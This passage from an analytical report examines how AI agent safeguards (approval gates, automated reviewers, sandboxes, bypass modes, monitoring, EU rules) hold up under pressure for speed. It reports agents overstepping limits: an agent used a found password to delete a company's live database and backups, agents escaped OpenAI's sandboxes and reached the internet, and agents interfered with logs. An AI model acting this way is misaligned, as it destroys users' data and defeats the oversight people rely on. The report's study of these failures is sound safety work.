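| Claude in Chrome, August 2026 | Approval gate for each new site; blocklist of high-risk sites; automated check of every action | A company's own list of allowed sites | Administrators decide who can use the tool and on which sites |
| n8n, December 2025 | None reported; runs can start automatically with no person involved | Guardrails that a business adds while designing its agent | The business that builds the agent |

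A row may leave out checks that exist. Monitors are the most likely to be left out, because they tend to run on the vendor's side, where users don't configure them. OpenAI wrote in November that its monitors covered most uses of its most advanced models, inside and outside the company, which would include much of the work people do in Codex. Anthropic's August comparison of real sessions drew on sessions that its safety systems had flagged, so Anthropic also monitors at least some use of Claude Code.

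The two leading coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, have nearly opposite defaults. Codex relies on an enforced boundary and a person's approval, so on the request to clean up old branches it would ask the user before contacting the server. In Claude Code, a reviewer model would decide, and the user might never see a question. Claude Code's sandbox is a separate setting.

### Who can turn the checks off

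Claude Code users change modes with a keyboard shortcut, but to use bypass mode they have to enable it when they start the session and accept a warning the first time. On Linux and macOS, Anthropic also prevents bypass mode from starting with full administrator rights unless the agent is in a recognised sandbox, whereas AutoGPT had no such obstacle in 2023.

Even bypass mode prompts the user before running a command that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder. By late November 2026, users could turn off that prompt too, with a setting whose name includes the words "even more dangerously". Anthropic tells them to do so only in an isolated environment whose contents they are willing to lose.

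Turning off the reviewer can also make the action log less reliable, because the reviewer by default blocks the agent from writing to its own session records. Interference with those records matters after an incident like those at OpenAI in October, which is another reason to keep a copy where the agent can't reach it.

Administrators have gained more control over these choices. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (June 2026) announced a setting that stops Copilot CLI and VS Code from automatically skipping permission prompts. It was the first safety control of this kind in GitHub's centrally managed enterprise settings. Anthropic offers an equivalent setting for Claude Code, and OpenAI lets companies restrict which sandbox modes their staff can select.

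For browser agents, the main decision is who can use them. In its guidance for administrators, Anthropic describes an organisation-wide switch, role-based permissions on some Enterprise plans, and a list of allowed sites. It suggests starting with a small group of users and a few trusted sites. The prompts and automated checks it describes apply within those limits.

### Thirty agents at the end of 2025

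The table covers a few prominent products, mostly from companies that publish a lot about safety. Staufer and colleagues looked at a broader group. They used language models to find 95 candidate agents and selected 30 that met their criteria on 31 December 2025.

To be included, each agent had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, change something outside itself and handle loosely specified requests. It also needed a sign of real-world importance, such as high search volume or a developer worth at least $1 billion. It had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without software engineering skills. The researchers included Claude Code because people can use code for general tasks, but excluded GitHub Copilot because they classed it as a coding-only tool.

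The final group contained 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for business workflows. Seven researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, or 1,350 in total. Each researcher handled certain categories of question for all 30 agents, which helps keep the standard consistent across products. A second person checked every entry, and the team resolved 37 disagreements by discussion.

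The entries draw on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, not on tests of how the agents behaved. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries. About a quarter replied, and only four gave substantive comments.

| Subject | Agents out of 30, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Approval | 3 command-line agents ask before sensitive operations such as file edits; 4 browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as payments |
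| Live oversight | 5 have a "watch mode" for critical actions |
| Intervention during a run | 20 document a way to pause or stop; 4 run autonomously with no documented way to stop |
| Sandboxing | 9 document a sandbox or virtual machine |
| Monitoring | 10 show detailed action traces with visible reasoning; 6 show only summarised reasoning |
| Disclosure to other people | 21 have no documented default for telling people they are dealing with an AI |
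| Disclosure of safety tests | 25 publish no internal safety results |

The approval counts don't add up to the total number of agents with an approval gate. ChatGPT agent, which Staufer and colleagues class as a chat application, asks for approval before a purchase. HubSpot Breeze, a platform for business agents, requires approval by default when a customer sets up an action, but its agents can also start automatically when data changes, and these background runs can proceed without approval. Whether a business agent needs approval can therefore depend on what starts it as well as on its approval setting.

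Products differ just as much in how users can stop a run. On some business platforms, customers can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to intervene once a task had begun. This is especially concerning because researchers had already documented prompt-injection weaknesses in two of the five browser agents.

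### What missing documentation means

Staufer and colleagues wrote "None" when they had confirmed that an agent lacked something, and "None found" when they had found no public information. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%). The share was highest for business platforms (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat applications (44%).

The count of nine agents with sandboxing is therefore a minimum. A business platform may isolate its agents but describe this only to customers, while a company such as OpenAI publishes long documents about its safeguards. Some of the apparent difference between the groups could come from what they publish. The researchers found a safety framework for only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, but they note that the others may have unpublished frameworks.

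Documentation can also make a product look safer than it is. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories, which shows how much Anthropic had disclosed but not how well the safeguards worked. A documented sandbox may be off by default, and most users may approve requests at a documented approval gate without reading them.

The gaps still matter to customers choosing an agent, because they can't plan around a safeguard they don't know about. Many business platforms also leave much of the safety work to customers. Seven of the 13 described ways for customers to set up guardrails but no sandboxing or other containment. This divides the safety work between a company that can't foresee every use of its platform and customers who can't inspect the model inside it.

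The Index also came too early to show the spread of automated reviewers. Of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, only Google had described its reviewer by the cutoff date. The counts above don't show how many agents have an automated reviewer, and several products have changed their defaults since then.

### Auto mode becomes the default

Claude Code changed the most. Anthropic released auto mode in the week of 23 March 2026 as a research preview, meaning it could still change substantially. Team customers got it first, with Enterprise and API access due within days, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Individual Pro users could use it from May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). Throughout this period, users had to select auto mode themselves.

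On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the individual and Team plans. Enterprise customers and people who use Claude through Anthropic's API or other companies' cloud services still had to opt in. Anthropic wanted to give their administrators time to review the change, and planned to make auto mode their default within about a month.

Large companies got the same default as individuals about six weeks after the first change, provided they had installed the new version. Anthropic's release notes show that on 25 September auto mode became the default for interactive sessions on outside cloud services. On 28 September Anthropic extended this to terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider.

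Users who had already chosen another default keep it, though Claude Code may prompt them once about switching. An administrator can set a different default for the whole company. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health data law, still start in manual mode, but their users can select auto mode.

On 29 September Anthropic also made auto mode the default for some unattended runs, which a script starts with no person present. By late November the default for these runs was manual mode again. Since nobody is there to answer a prompt, Claude Code blocks any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it to be approved. This default is more cautious than the one for sessions with a person present, and developers who want the reviewer to decide have to opt in.

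On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week, on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It would email Enterprise administrators before switching their organisations. The change would extend the reviewer beyond programmers, who can often read a command, to people who use Claude for general office work and would have had more trouble judging an approval prompt.

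These dates show which mode a new session starts in, but not how many sessions stay in auto mode, because users can switch to bypass mode.

### Codex still asks the user

OpenAI has been slower to change its default. When it released Auto-review in April, Trębacz and colleagues described the feature as "a safer default" for coding agents. But according to OpenAI's May documentation, requests to go beyond the sandbox still went to users unless they had chosen Auto-review. OpenAI notes that Auto-review has no effect if users have told Codex never to ask for approval, because Codex then produces no requests to review.

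The evidence after May is weaker because it comes from a personal blog about Codex. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a version of Codex released on 5 August automatically turns on Auto-review for models that specialise in cybersecurity. If the reviewer isn't available, requests go to the user for approval. Other models keep the approval policy the user configured.

*When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) also describes a Codex option, new in August, that users can add to a command to send approval requests to the reviewer. This suggests that Codex still sent them to the user by default that month, except with its specialised cybersecurity models.

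This difference between the companies may matter less than it seems. Codex's sandbox lets most actions run without a prompt, so its users have fewer requests to approve than Claude Code users had under its old default, and OpenAI had less need to replace the human approver. But each request that reaches a Codex user is for an action that would cross the sandbox's boundary, and the user may approve it as automatically as Anthropic's testers did.

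### How companies combine the mechanisms

Companies can add their own rules to a vendor's defaults. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how three Anthropic customers do this. Anthropic published these stories to promote the product, so they show what satisfied customers have done and aren't evidence of typical use.

Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, had begun building his own reviewer. Colleagues disliked approving every command, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip the checks. His program had a small model check each proposed action and automatically approve the routine 90%, while anything sensitive went to a person on Slack. He dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode, which has its own reviewer.

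Nuro now combines the reviewer with fixed rules. Engineers block the most dangerous commands in their settings, such as those that delete whole folders, and the reviewer checks much of the rest. Zhou uses auto mode for all his own coding, sometimes in three or four sessions at once. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he switches back to manual approval and reads each review before it goes out.

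Gusto, which sells software to small businesses, adds a check before the reviewer by routing the agent's connections to outside tools through a server the company controls. The server inspects prompts and limits what the tools can do. Chad Kunsman, an engineer there, uses auto mode for most work but switches out of it when a session can change live systems. He then lets Claude edit files freely and checks its other actions himself. He decides by weighing the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be.

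Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave all 550 employees access to Claude Code, with auto mode as the default. Evan Magnussen, who manages its engineering platform, configured his reviewer not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. He also relies on the company's records of agent activity, and said letting everyone build their own workflows without such records would be very dangerous.

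In these stories, people mostly step back in when an action reaches other people or affects live systems. Chrome's agent asks for confirmation at similar consequential steps. The protections differ in how much they depend on the user's memory. Nuro's refusal rules apply even when an engineer isn't thinking about them, while Kunsman has to notice that a task has become sensitive and change modes before the agent acts.

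When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI combines the sandbox, network limits, narrow permission rules and Auto-review, and employees can't override the settings that administrators enforce. OpenAI can test different settings on different teams while keeping a common minimum. Staff must sign in through the company's ChatGPT workspace, which keeps their Codex activity in its central logs. A small company would probably struggle to copy all of this, because it takes a security team to run.

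There is little independent evidence about ordinary companies. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from mid-2025, in which 62% said they were at least experimenting with agents, but caution that such reports are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. The figure also doesn't cover the checks companies place around their agents. The 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues is more relevant because it covers how companies set up their agents. Both surveys predate the reviewers from Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither can show how many companies now combine a reviewer with a sandbox, refusal rules and logs.

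### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act will require some human oversight and logging, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and stop them. Article 12 requires the systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.

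Whether an agent is high-risk depends largely on its use. A coding agent that deletes old branches normally wouldn't count as high-risk, however much damage it did. An agent that screens job applicants generally would, and its supplier would need to provide a way to stop it. That could be a problem for some business platforms, because three of the four agents in the Index with no documented stop control were business platforms.

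Article 14 asks developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It doesn't require a person to approve every action, and an approval gate where people say yes by reflex might fall short of effective oversight. An automated reviewer wouldn't meet the requirement by itself either, because the article is about oversight by people.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. Until those dates, these two articles don't oblige vendors to keep any of the checks they have built.

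## Whether the mechanisms hold up under pressure for speed and autonomy

Herd predicted in 2023 that developers would adopt safety reviews voluntarily because the extra cost would be low. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have since released reviewers, though no law required them to. But the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex replaced a person answering approval prompts, so they also sped up the work, which gives companies a reason to adopt them apart from safety. The prediction is less likely to hold for checks that slow the work down or matter only in a rare disaster that most users never see.

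### What a stop costs

The time an approval gate costs is the number of stops multiplied by the wait at each one. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 would have needed a person's approval. If each approval takes 30 seconds (an assumption), the total is

720 × 30 seconds = 21,600 seconds, or 6 hours.

With Auto-review there were three stops, which would take 90 seconds.

The result depends on where the person is. Someone watching the screen might answer each prompt in five seconds, which would cut the six hours to one. But Vorwerck tells of an engineer at Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished pull requests in the morning. The agent had worked until 5 a.m., and a single prompt at 10:05 would have stopped it for the whole night. For unattended work, going from three stops to none can therefore matter more than going from 720 to three.

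Gates also limit how many agents one person can run. In the snapshot, agents request approval about once every 14 actions. If an agent takes an action every ten seconds (another invented figure), it requests approval about every 140 seconds, and four agents together do so about every 35 seconds. If each answer takes 30 seconds, that person would spend about 30 of every 35 seconds answering requests.

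A reviewer also takes computing and time, but nobody has to sit through its checks. Whether it carries an alignment tax depends on what it replaces. The tax is negative when a reviewer replaces manual approval, but Auto-review "sacrifices speed for security" compared with full access, as Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge. The quarter of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode in June had no approval prompts to remove, so a reviewer could only slow them down. Herd's prediction has therefore held up well for people who were approving commands by hand, but it applies less to people who had already stopped.

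### The vendors' case for fewer stops

OpenAI and Anthropic both advertise the time saved by their automatic modes. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for a person roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. By April 2026, most of the model text that OpenAI's staff used in the Codex desktop app came from sessions with Auto-review. Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, says that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Anthropic also says that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests.

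The first two comparisons show only that the agents stop less, and bypass mode would do even better on that measure. The third measures output, but users chose auto mode themselves, and people who adopt a new tool early often differ from other users. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that early adopters of AI coding tools at one company were producing nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their colleagues before they adopted the tools. A simple comparison of the two groups would have attributed that difference to the tools. Anthropic doesn't say how it made its comparison, so the 25% figure isn't good evidence that auto mode caused the increase.

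Trębacz and colleagues also argue that stops are a security risk, because frustrated users switch to full access, write rules that allow every Python command, or approve things they don't understand. The bypass figures from Claude Code fit this argument. But the argument is also convenient for a company that sells autonomy, since almost any prompt annoys some users and so could be called a risk. It justifies removing a prompt only if the replacement catches at least as much.

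In August Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code subscribers on its individual and Team plans for the reviewer's tokens, and said it planned to do the same for Enterprise and cloud customers. Those subscribers no longer save money by turning the reviewer off. Anthropic now bears the cost, and could reduce it by using a smaller model or sending fewer actions for review. Users would have trouble noticing either change, though they notice false alarms immediately.

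### Code review when output doubles

The best long-term record of a human check under pressure comes from code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change before it joins the shared code. Unlike someone approving a command, the reviewer can take her time and can usually reverse a bad change. But in both cases, agents produce work faster than people can read it.

A study by He and colleagues followed an unnamed mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, and no company employee took part in the analysis.

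The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew 3.1 times, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21% of pull requests, while approvals without a comment stayed near 50%.

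Percentages hide part of the change because the total grew so much. If the shares and the volume have the same starting point, every 100 pull requests at the start became 310, and the numbers work out roughly as follows:

| | Start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by no person | 11 | 99 |
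| Reviewed automatically | 19 | 260 |

People at the company reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number of changes that no colleague had reviewed grew about ninefold.

The available measures of quality didn't get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. The company had also begun approving some changes automatically, but its target counted only merged pull requests, so it didn't reflect this change in who was checking the code.

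This evidence comes from one company with unusually generous conditions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and this hardly changed over the period. For pull requests with signs of AI, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed that gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for most of it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from roughly 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

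Automated review doesn't seem to have eased the load on human reviewers. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used it found it no easier to keep up with the volume and pace of reviews. The same paper quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents as a deliberate policy: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other companies are drifting towards the same practice without having made it a policy.

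### Erosion, substitution or selection

These changes have at least three possible explanations, and each predicts something different about safety.

On the erosion reading, companies remove people from the process because people are slow, and the replacement is worse than an attentive person would be. The decline in commented reviews and the fleet operators' low review rate support this. So does a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, described in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. 96% said they didn't trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. SonarSource sells software that scans code for faults, so it has an interest in the result, but the gap is large and suggests that developers skip checks they believe are necessary.

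The more hopeful reading is substitution, in which a better automated check replaces a weak human one, so the loss of the person matters less than it appears. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is the main evidence for this, and the company's sample of flagged sessions from real projects also supports it. The rate at which changes were undone stayed flat at He and colleagues' company, which is at least consistent with this reading.

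On the selection reading, companies keep the checks that inconvenience users little, whether or not those checks catch the rare severe case. Developers hear about false alarms constantly because users complain, but they get almost no feedback about a type of disaster that has not yet happened. The reasoning stage in Anthropic's reviewer, for example, removed most of the false alarms but let more overeager actions through. That was a sensible choice for a product that people have to use all day, but it traded some safety for convenience. A company that repeated that choice several times could end up with a reviewer that stops few harmful actions, even if no user objects to it.

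Some evidence counts against a purely selective account. Anthropic later improved the reviewer against Apollo's attacks, and OpenAI runs costly monitors, even though users mostly can't see these protections.

The answer may also depend on the type of harm. An automated reviewer can be better than tired users at catching commands such as a vague branch deletion, but still miss a deletion hidden in a database migration. Meanwhile, users can stop checking either kind of command. The average catch rate would then rise, while the worst cases would remain as likely as before.

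### What would tell them apart

The useful measure for deciding among the three readings is severe harm per million actions, including harm to people other than the user. Counts of approvals, stops or reviews can't distinguish the readings, because all three predict fewer people in the loop. Under erosion, the rate of severe harm should rise as people leave the loop. Under substitution, both mild and severe harms should fall. Under selection, common harms should fall but rare, severe ones should not.

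Anthropic has an opportunity to measure this. For about six weeks in August and September 2026, auto mode was the default for new individual and Team sessions but not yet for Enterprise ones. He and colleagues used a more elaborate version of the comparison this allows, which researchers call difference-in-differences. As an invented example, suppose severe incidents among individual and Team users fell from 10 to 6 per million actions, while those among Enterprise customers fell from 10 to 9 over the same weeks. The estimated effect of the new default would be

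(6 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −3 per million actions.

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a better model. The estimate would still be reliable only if the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and Enterprise customers may differ in ways that affect it. But it would avoid the self-selection that weakens Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions.

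Rare harms need planted tests as well, because a vendor could wait years for enough real ones. Suppose a reviewer blocks every one of n independent test cases of some severe kind. A tester can then be 95% confident that its miss rate for that kind is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Anthropic's March test included 52 real overeager actions. Even if all 52 were caught, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 5.6%. Getting it below 1% would take about 300 cases with no misses. A company could put such cases into ordinary sessions, with the harmful effect disabled, and test the reviewer and the user on the same ones. This would largely answer the objection that paid testers have nothing to lose.

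### Companies that put people back

Speed does not always win, as at least one company, Amazon, says it has added human approval after removing it. In December 2025 engineers at Amazon's cloud business let Kiro, the company's coding agent, change a live system without human intervention. According to Jacobs's summary of Financial Times reporting (*Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*), the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment of a service that shows customers their cloud costs. Parts of the service in mainland China were down for 13 hours.

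Amazon disputes the interpretation. It blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the same could have happened with any tool or by hand. It still introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", so a second engineer must now agree before anyone gets access to live systems. Amazon has an interest in playing down the agent's role, so its announcement of the new rule is good evidence that the rule exists. The rule covers everyone's access, with or without an agent, at a point where a mistake can reach customers.

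A second case at Amazon is much less clear. In March 2026 the company's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, relying on the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg (2026), *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports that Amazon denied this to Fortune. The company said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI at all. In that one, an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal page.

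Internal documents suggest that Amazon did add some checks. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites CNBC's report of a note in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing documents obtained by Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers needed two reviews for each change to 335 critical systems. Because the reset was temporary, it shows that a company can add checks after an outage, but not that it will keep them.

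In 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, in nine seconds. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, had hit a login problem during a routine task. It found a password in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The founder, Jer Crane, said there was no confirmation prompt, according to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*. He also complained that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing", a problem Yue had run into with her inbox a few months earlier.

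The password had been created for managing web addresses, but Railway gave every such password full powers. Mondaq's *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* reports that Railway has since added delays before deletions take effect. This is a new check, not one that Railway had removed and then restored. It may last longer than a prompt in the scaffold, because it applies to every customer's agent and no user can turn it off to save time.

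In the Kiro and PocketOS cases, the new check came after the damage and covered the place where it happened. That is better than no check, but it leaves new kinds of failure unchecked.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI accepted delay on a larger scale. In August 2026 it said that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

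A second pause followed after an agent in training reached the internet on 20 September. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

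These pauses delayed OpenAI's most valuable work, and the September one also led to repairs. OpenAI says the exercise found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while evading its monitors, though the company was assessing its own defences.

The pauses are weaker evidence about everyday checks than they look. Both followed incidents that OpenAI had to explain in public, and OpenAI alone decided when it had done enough. A pause is also a single decision by a few executives under public scrutiny, whereas an approval gate lasts only if thousands of users choose not to dismiss it when nothing has gone wrong. The monitoring is better evidence of lasting commitment, because OpenAI pays for it every day. But the company extended it to its cybersecurity evaluations only after agents in one of them had broken into Hugging Face.

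Other developers have released agents that had few checks from the start. Staufer and colleagues' survey of 30 agents found four that ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them. Commercial pressure probably has its largest effect on products like these, which have no gates to remove. Their developers may also get less public scrutiny than OpenAI when something goes wrong.

### What could keep a check in place

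A company has a financial reason to keep a check when the check prevents more damage to the company than it costs. Suppose a developer's time is worth $100 an hour, so the six hours of approvals in OpenAI's snapshot cost $600. Suppose also that 10 of the 720 requests are dangerous, that each would do $5,000 of damage, and that she catches 13.6% of them, like Anthropic's testers. Her approvals then prevent

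10 × 0.136 × $5,000 = $6,800

of damage. If her company would bear all of it, even this poor gate pays for itself. If the company would bear only 5%, because most of the damage falls on customers or strangers, the gate saves it $340 and costs $600. The break-even share is about 9%.

A reviewer that catches 89%, as Anthropic's did in the same experiment, would prevent $44,500 of damage. A company that bears 5% of the damage would save $2,225, probably far more than 720 short model calls cost. Good automated checks can therefore be worth keeping even for a company that bears little of the harm, which is the strongest part of Herd's argument.

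The company could also keep the developer's approval alongside the reviewer. The reviewer misses about 1.1 of the 10 dangerous requests, and in Anthropic's experiment people caught about 5% of what it missed. Her six hours of approvals would therefore prevent only about $280 of damage, so the company would drop the gate even if it bore every loss. At $500,000 per incident, the same six hours would prevent about $28,000. These numbers are invented, but they fit what Anthropic's customers do, which is to use auto mode for routine work and return to manual approval for live systems. Judging by this example, companies will probably drop human approval first where the typical loss is small or falls on somebody else.

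Customers already supply some of the pressure to keep checks. Nuro refused to let its engineers skip approvals, and at Garner Health the teams that handle core intellectual property were the most sceptical of skipping permissions. Vendors have a direct interest in checks too. Anthropic's reviewer once stopped Claude from making a deletion that would have taken down hundreds of the company's own processors during training jobs. In all these cases the organisation was protecting itself, and people outside it would have less influence over whether checks are kept.

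Liability could make a company bear more of the damage, but with agents it is often unclear which company that should be. In the PocketOS case, Mondaq's commentary criticises the credential's excessive powers, the missing confirmation step, the storage of backups beside the live data and the configuration of the agent. At least two companies were responsible for those failures, and a court might also consider the makers of the editor and the model. If each company can blame another, none has much reason to pay for an approval gate. Even a crude rule would help if it made clear who pays, and an action log would help a court apply it.

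Insurers could turn the same risk into a regular cost, for instance by charging lower premiums to companies that keep a sandbox on and require approval for changes to live systems. They would first need data on losses, which companies seldom publish. Insurers might also reward whatever is easiest to document. If a policy required only "human approval", for example, a company could comply by having someone approve every request without reading it.

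Outside audits can address that weakness if the auditors see the logs and test the checks themselves. The flaws that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring would have been hard to discover from published documents. An auditor can also compare this year's miss rate with last year's and notice when a vendor has traded protection for speed. But voluntary audits depend on the company continuing to invite the auditors.

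Law and shared standards can address the fear of losing to a less careful rival. If one developer uses 20% more computing power for monitoring and its competitors use none, it has to charge more or earn less. If all of them must monitor, the expense remains but the disadvantage mostly goes away. The European Union's postponed duties and the common standards that OpenAI's leaders have proposed could eventually remove some of that disadvantage. The wording of both matters, because a requirement to have a reviewer is easier to meet than one to show how many severe actions the reviewer misses.

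Finally, whoever stores the data can add a check without waiting for agent developers. A company that hosts code could keep every deleted branch for 30 days, much as Railway now delays deletions. This would take almost none of the user's time, and it would work in bypass mode and with agents that have no approval gate. It would not help with leaked secrets or mistaken payments, which can't be recalled once sent, so somebody still has to stop those beforehand and accept the delay.
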